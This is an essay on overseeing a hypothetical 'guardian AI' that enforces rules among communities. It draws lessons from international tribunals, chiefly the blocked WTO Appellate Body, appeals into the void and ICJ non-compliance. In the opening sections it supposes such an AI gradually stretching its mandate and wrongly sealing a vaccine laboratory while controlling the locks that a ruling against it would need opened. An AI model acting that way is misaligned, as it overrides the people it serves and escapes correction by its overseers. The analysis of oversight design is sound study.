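# What the failures of international tribunals teach about overseeing a guardian AI

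## What a guardian AI would enforce, and how international tribunals work

A guardian AI is a proposed AI system with authority to enforce a limited set of common rules among communities that otherwise govern themselves. The communities might be countries, or smaller groups whose values differ too much for them ever to agree on a shared government. The common rules, called the framework, would cover only the few matters on which one community can ruin the rest, such as the release of an engineered virus. They would not cover schools, taxes or religion.

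A system with that much power will sometimes use it wrongly, and the people living under it would need a dispute body, meaning a tribunal that hears their complaints and rules on them. Nobody has built one, but governments have built international tribunals, which have spent decades trying to judge parties much stronger than themselves. Some have failed badly. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had no working appeals tribunal since December 2019, because one member blocked every new appointment. Some states have defied judgments of the International Court of Justice, and others have pulled out of treaties that let foreign investors sue them. How much of this would happen again with a guardian AI depends on what exactly the AI would be and on the details of how the tribunals work.

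### A definition in five conditions

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, defines something very close to a guardian AI under the name "bounded superintelligent authority". The paper asks whether existing theories of government can cope with such a system at all. An arrangement counts only if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. An AI system substantially more capable than any person or human institution, across a broad range of matters that bear on governing, holds a defined role in a structure with several levels of government.
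2. A constitution limits the system's authority to a stated domain.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything they have not expressly handed up.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role, through override mechanisms that the constitution spells out.
5. The arrangement needs reauthorisation at regular intervals.

This differs from a world government because its domain is limited and lower levels keep some authority. Rost's examples of a domain are resolving coordination failures, monitoring risks to human survival, and verifying that states comply with treaties. The last two involve only observation. A guardian AI also acts on what it observes, which causes most of the problems discussed in the following pages.

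The definition rests on two assumptions. The first is that the AI is minimally aligned, meaning that it at least tries to carry out its mandate rather than pursue a separate goal. Rost concedes that questions of governance are moot if this assumption fails, so the cases worth planning for are those where the AI makes a mistake or reads its mandate too broadly while trying to do its job. The second assumption is that there is a single AI at the top. Having several systems check one another would change the analysis, and Rost sets that possibility aside for simplicity.

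The superior capability in the first condition is both the reason to want such a system and the reason to worry about it. It creates a capability asymmetry, a gap in ability so wide that the overseers cannot judge the AI's work independently. Rost argues that this gap would weaken several kinds of oversight together.

The paper also gives a reason for having a dispute body. A bounded mandate tends to grow, and Rost describes three ways this could happen. Legislatures could give the AI more work because it has done well. A pandemic or a war could push the AI past its limits, with everyone approving afterwards because the intervention succeeded. Or the boundary could be vague from the start, so that an AI good at spotting connections between problems keeps finding reasons to cross it. For vague boundaries, Rost prescribes independent adjudication, in which someone other than the AI decides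 where the mandate stops. The paper proposes no implementation, so it leaves open who would sit on that body and who would carry out its decisions. Its test cases include central banks, Roman dictators and the European Commission, but no international tribunal, so the comparison with the WTO and the other tribunals is an inference from Rost's definition, not a claim the paper makes.

### Why some writers expect one, or want one

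No guardian AI exists, and Rost takes no position on whether one is feasible or desirable. Others think something like it is coming, or that it would solve an old problem.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to take on three legal roles. They will be subjects of law, because their actions can break it; consumers of law, because they will sign contracts and go to court; and "producers and enforcers" of law, to the extent that people let them write, interpret and administer it. Kolt gives no date, grants that there are compelling reasons to doubt both the feasibility and the wisdom of building superintelligent agents, and argues only that lawyers should prepare. The paper is evidence that serious people anticipate AI enforcement of law in general, but weaker evidence that they anticipate a guardian AI with a fixed mandate.

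The case for a guardian AI starts from what political scientists call the commitment problem. Two rival states may both prefer a settlement to an arms race, yet neither dares to disarm, because the other could break its promise once it was stronger. No one enforces promises between great powers the way courts and police do inside a country.

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. As long as the United States and China are both unsure which of them would win, each should prefer a deal to share future power or resources over an all-or-nothing gamble. The gains from such a deal shrink as the uncertainty resolves, so they would have to make it early. The deal is also worthless unless the eventual winner keeps its promise. Forethought therefore expects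 that such treaties would need AI-enabled monitoring and enforcement, and suggests advanced AI could also act as a "mutually trusted arbiter" on questions that are otherwise hard to settle.

One reader of the essay replied that powerful parties have often broken their deals. This is a good objection to a promise that nobody enforces, but a weaker one to an enforcer that can compel the stronger side, which is the whole appeal of the idea. However, both sides would have to trust the enforcer, and a state that feared its rival's future strength would now have to consider the AI's strength as well.

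### The sealed laboratory

An arbiter decides a dispute, while an enforcer makes the parties comply with the decision. The two roles are easy to confuse when the same AI might fill both.

Suppose the framework forbids communities from making a virus that could start a pandemic. A guardian AI notices that one community's laboratory has been buying suspicious materials, concludes that the laboratory is breaking the rule, cuts its power and locks its doors. The community files a complaint, saying that the laboratory makes vaccines.

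Adjudication is deciding whether someone broke a rule and what must follow. Enforcement is making that decision take effect, by force, sanction or technical means. Before anyone complained, the AI had already done both by judging the community and then acting on that judgment. The dispute body now decides the case afresh, with the AI as the respondent, the party that has to answer the complaint. If the community wins, the dispute body orders the AI to reopen the laboratory and leave it alone unless new evidence turns up.

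The community now has a written ruling, but the doors are still locked and the AI controls the locks. If the AI opens them, that is compliance (conduct that matches what a ruling requires, whatever the reason for it), and nobody needs to force anything. If it does not, someone else must be able to open them, and in a world that has handed enforcement to an AI it is not obvious who could. The human override in Rost's definition is presumably the intended answer. But suspending or dissolving the AI's whole role is a drastic response to a dispute over one laboratory, and the other communities might well refuse to give up their protection against pandemics so that one neighbour can regain its laboratory.

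It is also unclear who the respondent would be in law. AI agents currently have no legal personhood, and Kolt points out that it is awkward to hold a human liable for what an autonomous agent did. Kolt still treats such agents as "de facto" subjects of law, since their behaviour either complies with a rule or violates it, whatever their legal status. A dispute body could take the same view and address its orders to the AI, the people who run it, or both.

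### Who sits, who sues and who carries out the ruling

International tribunals routinely face the laboratory problem, with a state in the AI's place. The losing state usually controls what the ruling requires it to change.

The **WTO** settles trade disputes under a treaty, the *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994). Only member governments can bring a case, and only against other members. The two sides must first hold talks, and if these fail to settle the dispute within 60 days, the complaining government can demand a panel, normally of three people, who examine the facts and the law and write a report. If the parties cannot agree on the panellists within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to appoint them. Either party can appeal the report on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats and four-year terms,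 each renewable once. Three members hear each appeal, so the quorum, the smallest number with which the body can act, is three.

A report becomes binding once the membership adopts it, which happens automatically unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The drafters chose this rule, called negative consensus, to fix a flaw in the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, which let a government facing a complaint block the panel or, later, the panel's report. But they kept the veto over appointing Appellate Body judges, which requires ordinary consensus and so fails if one member at the meeting formally objects.

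The losing government carries out the ruling itself, by changing the offending law or tariff. It gets a reasonable time to do so, and the guideline maximum is 15 months when an arbitrator sets the period. If it has not complied by then, the two sides negotiate over compensation, which is voluntary. If they cannot agree, the winner can get permission to suspend trade concessions, for instance by raising its own tariffs, up to the value of the harm it suffered. The WTO does not seize property or impose fines. Even so, the WTO Chairs Programme's *WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism* (2024) counts 621 disputes up to the end of 2023, of which about 350 went to adjudication, and describes compliance in those as high.

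The WTO text bars a member from deciding for itself that another has broken the rules and then retaliating. The member has to go through the tribunal first. A guardian AI would work in the opposite order, closing the laboratory and answering for it later. With a dangerous virus that may be unavoidable, since a WTO panel normally has six months to report. But a wrongly accused community would already have been harmed by the time anybody ruled.

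The **International Court of Justice (ICJ)** is the principal court of the United Nations. It has 15 judges, whom the General Assembly and the Security Council elect for nine-year terms. Only states can be parties to its cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) notes that this excludes government officials as well as private individuals. According to the court's public guide, a state can take up the grievance of one of its nationals, but the dispute then becomes one between states. A guardian AI could not be a party to a case there, and neither could the community unless it was a state.

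A judgment binds both parties and cannot be appealed, and the UN Charter requires every member to comply with decisions in cases to which it is a party. The court has no police, so it relies on the losing state to comply. If that state refuses, the winner can turn to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

In **investor-state arbitration**, a foreign investor, such as a mining company whose licence a government has cancelled, brings a claim directly against the state under a treaty, a contract or a law. Many of these cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which operates under the *Convention on the Settlement of Investment Disputes*. ICSID has no permanent judges. Unless the parties agree otherwise, each side picks one arbitrator and the two sides agree on a third, who presides. If any seat is still empty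 after 90 days, either side can ask the chairman of ICSID's council, who is the President of the World Bank, to fill it. A state cannot stop the case by refusing to take part, because the tribunal can proceed to an award without it.

The award is binding and there is no appeal. A separate committee can annul it, but only on a short list of grounds such as corruption or a failure to give reasons. Every country that has joined the convention must enforce the money part of an award as if it were a final judgment of its own courts, so an investor can pursue a defaulting state's assets abroad. The ordinary rules of state immunity still apply, however, and can protect property from seizure. Of the three systems, only this one makes third parties with no stake in the dispute responsible for enforcement. It would be of limited help with the sealed laboratory, because the convention requires foreign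 courts to enforce payment but not an order to open the laboratory.

The system is also busy. The law firm report HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026) puts the total at 1,118 registered cases by 30 June 2026. UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, counts 1,463 known cases under investment treaties by the end of 2025. The totals overlap but don't match, because ICSID's includes disputes under contracts and national laws. ICSID registered 63 new cases in 2025, its second-highest total for a calendar year, but UNCTAD finds that yearly treaty filings since 2022 have stayed below the level of 2015 to 2021.

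### Jurisdiction by consent

Unlike a defendant in a criminal court, a state can more or less choose whether an international tribunal may judge it. Jurisdiction by consent is the rule that a tribunal can judge a state only if that state has agreed to it. The International Court of Justice calls this a fundamental principle, and bases it on the idea that states are sovereign and free to choose how they resolve their disputes.

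States can agree in several ways, which differ mostly in timing. At the ICJ, two states can agree to submit an existing dispute. Or they may have signed one of the more than 300 treaties with a clause that sends future disputes about the treaty to the court. A state can also declare that it accepts the court's jurisdiction in general, towards any other state that has done the same. It may attach reservations that set a time limit or exclude whole categories of dispute.

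A government that joins the WTO accepts its dispute system along with the trade rules. In investment arbitration, by contrast, joining the ICSID convention does not by itself expose a state to claims. The state must also consent in writing, and it commonly does so in a treaty that serves as a standing offer to investors from the other country. An investor accepts the offer by filing a case. Once both sides have consented, neither can withdraw its consent alone. HSF Kramer reports that of the new ICSID cases in the year to June 2026, 62% rested on treaties between two countries, 24% on other treaties and 8% on contracts.

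A state that can already see a complaint coming has every reason to refuse consent, so tribunals depend on consent that states gave years earlier, when they did not know which side of a case they would be on. Similarly, it seems the communities would need to write the dispute body's jurisdiction into the guardian AI's mandate before switching it on. The regular reauthorisation in Rost's definition complicates this a little, because each renewal is also a chance to reopen the terms.

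### Three levers

A respondent that expects to lose, or a powerful member that dislikes the direction of a tribunal's rulings, can try to make the tribunal ineffective. Governments have done this by controlling who sits on the tribunal, whether its rulings are carried out, or which cases it can hear.

Whoever controls appointments to a tribunal can determine whether anyone is available to hear a case. At the WTO, one objection can block an appointment at the appeal stage. The panel stage is much less vulnerable because the Director-General can make the appointments if needed, as ICSID's chairman can there. If the guardian AI's operators had held a veto over appointments to the dispute body, the community with the sealed laboratory might have had nobody to complain to.

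After a ruling, the ICJ and the WTO both depend on the losing party to carry it out, and any pressure to comply comes from other states. The guardian AI controls enforcement from the start because it runs the locks.

A state can keep a case away from a tribunal by withholding consent to its jurisdiction, limiting that consent with reservations, or leaving the treaty. The ICSID convention lets a member leave on six months' written notice, but consent it gave before the notice remains binding. The convention also lets each tribunal decide whether it has jurisdiction, so a respondent cannot end a case just by denying that jurisdiction. If a dispute body lacked that rule, the AI or whoever runs it could stop a challenge to a laboratory closure by claiming that the closure was a matter of public safety and outside the body's remit.

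## How blocked appointments stopped the WTO Appellate Body

The Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals because the United States objected, meeting after meeting, to filling its empty seats. The rule on appointments let a single government block new members, so the United States did not have to amend the treaty or leave the organisation. A separate rule on appeals then let any government that lost a case escape the result.

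### What one member can block

All WTO members sit on a committee called the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), which runs the system. Requests to set up a panel, adopt a report or authorise retaliation pass there by negative consensus, so only a unanimous refusal can stop them. Van den Bossche (2021), in *The Demise of the WTO Appellate Body*, points out that somebody always wants the decision, usually the government that asked for the panel or won the case. Members have never managed to refuse one. (Van den Bossche used to chair the Appellate Body, so he knows the machinery from the inside, but he is hardly a neutral witness to its downfall.)

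A respondent can delay a panel slightly. On 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties, including one of 25% on nearly all Brazilian products. The United States objected, and the DSB postponed the decision, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, it gets its panel automatically. China obtained a panel against India this way earlier in the year.

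Appointments, by contrast, require ordinary consensus under Articles 2.4 and 17.2 of the WTO's dispute settlement treaty. A single member's objection can therefore block an appointment, and the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) can't resort to a vote. The General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, formally has that option.

For two decades this hardly mattered. A committee of five ambassadors and the Director-General interviewed candidates and proposed names, which members accepted. Van den Bossche counts only one objection to a proposed candidate before 2017, when Chinese Taipei resisted the appointment of a Chinese national in 2008.

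Article 16.4 extended the damage to panel reports. Once a party gives notice of an appeal, the DSB may not consider the panel's report for adoption "until after completion of the appeal". This rule makes sense when the Appellate Body is working, because a ruling that may still be reversed shouldn't bind anyone. If the Appellate Body has no judges, though, the appeal is never completed and the report never becomes binding. The drafters may have missed this. *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body* (Pan, 2025) reports that Geraldo Vidigal, a trade lawyer who studied the negotiating history, found signs that nobody had noticed the problem. The drafters also expected appeals to be rare, but governments appealed more than two-thirds of panel reports.

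### Seven seats, emptied in 41 months

A warning came in May 2016, when the United States refused to reappoint Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, who was finishing his first four-year term. *US stands alone in vetoing reappointment of Chang to AB* (Raja, 2016) reports that no other WTO member openly supported the refusal. All thirteen living former members of the Appellate Body expressed their concern in a letter to the chair of the Dispute Settlement Body, reproduced in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Former Appellate Body Members Weigh in on the Recent U.S. Actions* (2016). Chang still left, but WTO members then agreed to appoint another Korean, Hyun Chong Kim, so the objection removed one judge without shrinking the tribunal.

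From 2017 the United States objected to filling any seat at all, and a block of that kind works like a clock. Suppose the seven four-year terms are evenly staggered. Four years is 48 months, so a term runs out every 48/7, or about 6.9, months. The first expiry leaves six members. Hearing an appeal takes three, so the body fails when it drops to two, which happens at the fifth expiry, four intervals after the first:

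4 × 48/7 ≈ 27.4 months.

More generally, a tribunal with *n* seats, a quorum of *q* and terms of length *T* lasts (*n* − *q*) × *T*/*n* from the first expiry under a total block. The real terms were not evenly spaced, and one member resigned, so the actual dates differ from the model:

| Members left | Even schedule, months after first expiry | Actual months | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández's second term ended on 30 June 2017 |
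| 5 | 6.9 | 1 | Hyun Chong Kim resigned on 1 August 2017 |
| 4 | 13.7 | 5.4 | Peter Van den Bossche's second term ended in December 2017 |
| 3 | 20.6 | 15 | Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing's first term ended on 30 September 2018, without a second |
| 2 | 27.4 | 29.3 | Ujal Singh Bhatia's and Thomas Graham's terms both ended on 10 December 2019 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 29.3 | (the same day) |
| 0 | 41.1 | 41 | Hong Zhao's term ended on 30 November 2020 |

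The tribunal lost its quorum about two months later than the model predicts and lost its last member almost exactly when predicted, but the actual decline was much less steady. Kim's resignation sped it up early, and by October 2017 Intellectual Property Watch (2017) was warning that the body would soon be down to four members. Three remained after September 2018, exactly enough to hear a case, and no further term expired for more than fourteen months, so appeals did not stop that October, as Third World Network, which follows trade talks for developing countries, had expected. But with only three members, nobody could replace one who had a conflict of interest in an appeal, and Van den Bossche writes that members stepped aside more often than people thought.

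The block stopped the Appellate Body in 27 months, less than one American presidential term, so a single administration could start and complete it. The Appellate Body's four-year terms made this easier. With the nine-year terms of the International Court of Justice, the block would have taken about 62 months. The Appellate Body might still have failed, because the Biden administration continued the block it inherited. But the other WTO members would have had five years to find a solution, with an American presidential election during that time.

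In late 2018 the European Union, China, India and others proposed changes to address American complaints that the Appellate Body had exceeded its mandate, and the United States rejected them. David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, then led months of informal talks, in which the United States took little part and offered no specific proposal. The other members produced a draft compromise in October 2019, which the United States also rejected.

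Thirteen appeals were pending when the quorum lapsed. WTO members let the judges, most of whose terms had ended, finish a few appeals they had already heard, but ten got no decision. According to Stewart (2020), in *WTO Dispute Settlement*, the last reports came out on 9 June 2020, in a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco. The tribunal's staff moved to other parts of the WTO.

### Appeals into the void

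An appeal into the void is an appeal to the Appellate Body while it has no members. The ruling on the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate and energy law of 2022, illustrates the effect of such an appeal.

The law offers bonus tax credits to clean energy projects that use enough American-made material. China complained, and on 30 January 2026 a panel found that these bonuses broke WTO agreements on trade in goods, investment measures and subsidies (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). Without an appeal, the panel's report would have become binding, and the United States would have had to change the credits or risk WTO-authorised retaliation.

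Instead, the United States appealed at a meeting on 24 February. At the same meeting, it blocked for the 95th time a proposal to start choosing judges who could hear the appeal (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Under Article 16.4, the panel's report now can't be adopted until the appeal is completed, so the credits can stay and China has no right under WTO rules to retaliate over them.

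The United States has appealed into the void more often than any other government. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis 2024) covers all 25 panel reports from 2020 to 2022. In three of the disputes, both governments had agreed beforehand to send any appeal to arbitration. In the other 22, the loser could appeal into the void, and did so in 18, or about 82%. The United States filed eight of these appeals, India filed three, and Morocco, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, the European Union, Pakistan and China filed one each.

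Governments appealed most panel reports before the breakdown too. Pahis puts the rate at roughly 90% for reports issued shortly before it, so the 82% does not mean that losing governments became more likely to appeal. They kept appealing, but with no Appellate Body to hear the case, an appeal was now as good as a win.

Respondents filed 17 of the 18 appeals into the void. A respondent that loses before the panel can cancel the loss by appealing, but a losing complainant gains nothing, because the Appellate Body cannot reverse the panel. Pahis compares this to a coin toss in which the respondent wins on heads and the complainant loses on tails. When the parties had agreed, before or after the panel reported, to arbitrate appeals instead, respondents appealed only two of their five losses. Five cases can't prove much, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if many appeals into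 the void are filed just to avoid the ruling.

The running total is less certain, but 25 looks about right. The director of the WTO's legal affairs division gave that figure in September 2026, including four from the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Pan's earlier count of 31 pending cases, from December 2024, is higher, but it appears to include the ten appeals stranded when the quorum lapsed. Without those, 21 remain, and four more bring the total to 25. The two counts may not treat every case alike, so the match could be partly luck.

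The loss of the Appellate Body can also keep a complainant from enforcing a ruling it won long ago. The Philippines challenged Thailand's taxes and customs rules on imported cigarettes in 2008 and won, and in 2011 the Appellate Body upheld the main findings. Thailand said it had complied, but two further panels, in 2018 and 2019, sided with the Philippines. Thailand appealed both reports while the Appellate Body still had its last three members, but the body lost its quorum before deciding the appeals. When the Philippines asked in 2020 for permission to retaliate, Thailand replied that the Philippines had to wait until the appeals were over. An Australian ambassador mediated for a year and a half, and the two governments agreed in 2022 to set up a channel for further talks.

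Pahis doubts that such mediation is a fair substitute. If the talks failed, Thailand would keep its rules, while the Philippines would keep suffering from them with no legal recourse. Any bargain struck on those terms will favor the respondent.

A body that hears disputes about a guardian AI could fail in the same way if its charter let the AI's operators veto appointments and suspend orders by appealing them. The community with the sealed laboratory could win its case, but the laboratory could stay sealed for as long as the appeal bench had no members.

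### The substitute tribunal

Members who wanted to keep an appeal stage created one that the United States could not block. Article 25 of the dispute settlement treaty lets two governments agree to settle a dispute by arbitration without anyone else's consent. In 2020 nineteen participants, counting the European Union as one, promised to use such arbitration for appeals among themselves, and not to file those appeals with the Appellate Body while it could not hear them. The European Commission's *Interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes becomes effective* (2020) announced that this agreement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), took effect on 30 April 2020.

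The participants choose a pool of ten arbitrators, three of whom hear each appeal, by rotation. The arbitrators are supposed to rule within 90 days and to decide only what the dispute requires. Both limits were responses to American complaints about the Appellate Body. The participants still fill the pool by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The arrangement works because the United States, which used this veto at the WTO, has not joined.

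Membership of the MPIA has grown steadily. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants as of March 2026, including China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Counting the EU's 27 countries as well as the EU itself brings the total to 61 of the WTO's 166 members. The United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea are not on the list, and they filed 13 of the 18 appeals into the void that Pahis counted. So the governments most likely to appeal into the void have mostly kept the option to do so.

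Arbitrators have decided two appeals under the MPIA so far. The first concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, which the European Union had challenged. The arbitrators issued their award in December 2022, within the 90-day limit. The second, in 2025, concerned a European Union complaint about orders that Chinese courts had made in patent cases.

The MPIA has produced only two awards in six years. In *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a WTO release reprinted by EIN Presswire, the Director-General argues that its success lies in its members' promise not to appeal into the void, rather than in the number of appeals. A case about Mexican avocados gives this some support. Costa Rica lost it in 2022 and agreed to carry out the panel's ruling without appealing. Both countries belonged to the MPIA, so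 Costa Rica could not appeal into the void. Still, governments that volunteer for binding appeals are probably more inclined to comply in the first place, and a few cases settled without appeal can't show how much the promise itself contributed.

The promise also applies only to disputes between participants. In November 2025 the European Union, the MPIA's main promoter, appealed into the void in a dispute with Indonesia over stainless steel. It said it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to use the MPIA for the case. Indonesia also appealed.

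Occasionally two governments reach a deal after the rulings are in. Türkiye lost to the European Union over medicines at about the same time as the European Union lost to Türkiye over steel. Each could have blocked the other's victory with an appeal, so they agreed to send any appeal in either case to arbitrators. Türkiye appealed and lost, and the European Union let its own loss stand. The deal depended on the coincidence of the two losses. Pahis worries that a complainant without a loss of its own might break a rule on purpose to have one to trade.

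### Could the other members have outvoted the United States?

The most obvious objection is that the other WTO members gave up too easily. If the DSB can't vote, the General Council could perhaps have appointed the judges by majority. Pieter Jan Kuijper, a law professor, proposed this in November 2017, when the Appellate Body still had five judges and the other WTO members had two years to act.

Pan sets out the legal argument in detail. The agreement that founded the WTO allows the General Council to decide by a majority of votes cast "unless otherwise provided". Kuijper argued that this agreement outranks the dispute settlement treaty wherever the two conflict, so the power to vote should prevail. Henry Gao, another trade lawyer, added that the consensus rule applies only when the General Council meets as the DSB. Article 17.2 also requires members to fill vacancies as they arise, and it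 is hard to treat the consensus rule as inviolable when it is being used only to break that requirement.

Vidigal disagreed, arguing that the treaty does provide otherwise because it assigns appointments to the DSB, which needs consensus. In his reading, this specific rule displaces the general one, so there is no conflict to resolve. The consensus rule may even have a respectable purpose, which is to keep anyone a member finds unacceptable off the bench. He also cited an old International Court of Justice opinion to argue that one party's breach does not entitle the others to form a tribunal in a way the treaty doesn't allow.

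Pan favours voting, arguing that lawyers should read an organisation's founding treaty in a way that keeps the organisation working. He thinks the backing of three quarters of the members would create a strong presumption that the vote was lawful. The argument is reasonable, but competent specialists have read the same few treaty articles and reached opposite conclusions, so the text alone probably doesn't settle whether a vote would be lawful.

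It is clearer that members did not want to try. By November 2026, 132 of them were sponsoring the proposal to start filling the seats. That is almost 80%, more than Pan's three quarters, but signing a request is much easier than outvoting the largest contributor to the WTO's budget. WTO members have avoided voting since the organisation's first year, and small countries in particular value a system in which nobody can outvote them either. Some members wanted changes to the Appellate Body themselves and feared that reviving it would remove the pressure for reform. Others thought the United States might leave.

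To address these fears, Pan proposes appointing six judges instead of seven, as a sign that the vote is an emergency repair, and declaring that it sets no precedent. He also suggests that members could promise not to bring cases against the United States before the revived tribunal until they had settled its concerns. That promise would give up much of the benefit of filling the seats. If a majority had filled them in 2019, an American appeal would have gone to sitting judges, and the DSB would have adopted their report over American objections. The United States might still have ignored the result, but the winner could have retaliated lawfully. With Pan's promise, the revived tribunal would mainly serve disputes among the other members, and the MPIA already does this for a large share of them.

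So members probably had at least an arguably legal way around one government's veto. The veto stood because 132 other governments judged that trying to override it would do more harm than going without an appeals tribunal.

### Is the loss as serious as it looks?

Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* (2023), thinks the alarm is overdone. He observed that governments kept bringing cases to panels, and that the panels kept following the Appellate Body's old decisions even though it could no longer correct them. The old system had its own failures. The European Union put up with years of retaliation over beef hormones and bananas rather than comply, and Antigua won the right to retaliate against the United States over internet gambling but never found a way to use it. Most world trade still runs under WTO tariffs and customs rules without litigation. Howse would carry on with the current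 system and try some experiments like the MPIA.

He is right that panels still function and that they did not throw out twenty years of case law. His claim of a "steady stream" of cases is more doubtful. Governments started 39 disputes in 2018, but only 22 from 2020 to 2022. That is about seven a year, against an average of 24 a year over the previous quarter century. Other things may have contributed, but as Pahis notes, a government has less reason to spend years on a case when the loser can block the result by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal. Still, 14 of those 22 disputes involved at least one government outside the MPIA, so complainants sometimes thought a panel report worth having even though the other side could block it.

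The situation has improved a little since then. Members brought 10 disputes in 2024 and 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). That is still only about half the old average. The Director-General's release from early 2026 lists five panel reports in two years that members adopted without an appeal, and eight disputes that the parties resolved themselves. Appeals into the void have also slowed. If 18 followed the panel reports of 2020 to 2022 and the total is now 25, governments have filed only about seven since.

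This supports Howse's case, but less than it first appears to. WTO members are filing fewer disputes, so there are fewer rulings to appeal. A count of settlements also leaves out their terms. Each side in those talks knew that the respondent could appeal into the void if it disliked the ruling, and the same imbalance left the Philippines with a channel for further talks.

The system still seems to work for governments that were willing to comply anyway or that want to keep a good relationship with the other side. It does much less for a complainant facing a strong government determined to keep its policy, as China found in February 2026. The second kind of case matters most for judging a guardian AI, because a dispute body that can bind only a willing respondent would be useless when it was most needed.

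### The 102nd refusal

At the Dispute Settlement Body meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start choosing new Appellate Body judges. The first version of the proposal, in November 2017, had 23 sponsors. At the 2026 meeting, more than 25 members spoke in support. The United States refused again, saying it could not accept a fully working Appellate Body during talks on reform. Colombia replied that the talks were no reason to leave the seats empty.

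By then members had been talking for years. In 2022 ministers set themselves a deadline of 2024 for a fully working dispute system. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, ran informal talks through 2023 and produced a long draft that covered nearly everything except appeals. In February 2024 his government reportedly dismissed him, and the talks passed to Usha Dwarka-Canabady of Mauritius. The deadline passed without a deal. Near the end of that year, one of the officials leading the discussions on appeals said members were still "far apart" on who could appeal, to what sort of body, and how closely it should review a panel's work.

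Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), compiled by two long-time observers of the WTO, shows no reported movement on dispute settlement between December 2024 and September 2026. The ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 spent a day on WTO reform without a meaningful outcome. The DSB's new chair, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, restarted discussions in June, but a month earlier the United States had complained that repeating the appointments proposal contributed nothing to reform, as Kanth (2026) reported in *Trade*.

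So far the new discussions consist of information sessions. The session on 27 October 2026 dealt partly with making panel reports final. If members agreed to that, governments could no longer block a ruling by appealing to a body without judges, and no one would have to appoint any. Losing governments would also have no protection against legal errors by panels, which the drafters created the Appellate Body to correct. The United States had already asked in 2024 whether the system needed an appeal stage. Amending the dispute settlement treaty takes consensus, so any reform will need US agreement.

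## What happens when a state defies the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has trouble getting states to comply with its rulings, because the losing state still controls the army, prison or stretch of border that the ruling concerns. It has not run out of judges as the Appellate Body did, because the General Assembly and the Security Council elect them and no single government can keep a seat empty.

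### Article 94

Under Article 94 of the Charter of the United Nations, each member "undertakes to comply" with the court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If a state breaks this promise, the other party may go to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary", make recommendations or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment.

Llamzon (2007) points out in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* that, under the second paragraph, only the winning state can apply to the Council, and the Council may decline to act. The paragraph also mentions only "judgments", which seems to exclude the temporary orders the court issues during a case. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a measure. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from some votes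 on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Article 94, so a permanent member can veto the enforcement of a judgment against itself.

The UN Charter's drafters deliberately gave enforcement to a political body, the Security Council. They feared that a defied judgment would create new tensions between states, and thought that only a political body could respond quickly. But *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) reports that the Council has never used this power. Julia Sebutinde, a judge on the court, describes compliance as voluntary in practice and enforcement as a political process.

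Honduras used the procedure in January 2002. It complained that El Salvador was delaying the marking of a border that the court had drawn ten years earlier, and asked the Council to step in. El Salvador denied causing any undue delay. The two countries finished marking the border in 2006 without any enforcement by the Council.

### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States was arming the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and in early 1984 the CIA had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua filed a case against the United States on 9 April 1984. Three days earlier the United States, expecting the case, had announced that its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction would no longer cover disputes with Central American countries. But when it accepted that jurisdiction in 1946, it had promised to give six months' notice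 before ending its acceptance. The judges held that the promise applied to this change too, and in November 1984 they ruled that they could hear the case.

In January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in the case. Later that year it withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, too late to affect a case already under way. The court can proceed without a respondent, but the judges must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is sound in fact and law, so Nicaragua still had to prove its case.

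On 27 June 1986, in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the ICJ ruled that the United States had acted illegally by arming and training the Contras and by mining Nicaragua's harbours. The United States had not consented to the court hearing disputes under multilateral treaties unless every affected country was a party to the case, and the judges decided by eleven votes to four that they had to respect this limit. They therefore did not apply the UN Charter, and based their ruling on customary law (rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law) and a friendship treaty between the two countries. They also found that an American manual had encouraged the Contras to commit abuses, but not that this made the United States legally responsible for the abuses themselves. They ordered the United States to stop its illegal acts and to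 pay compensation, and left the amount to be decided later.

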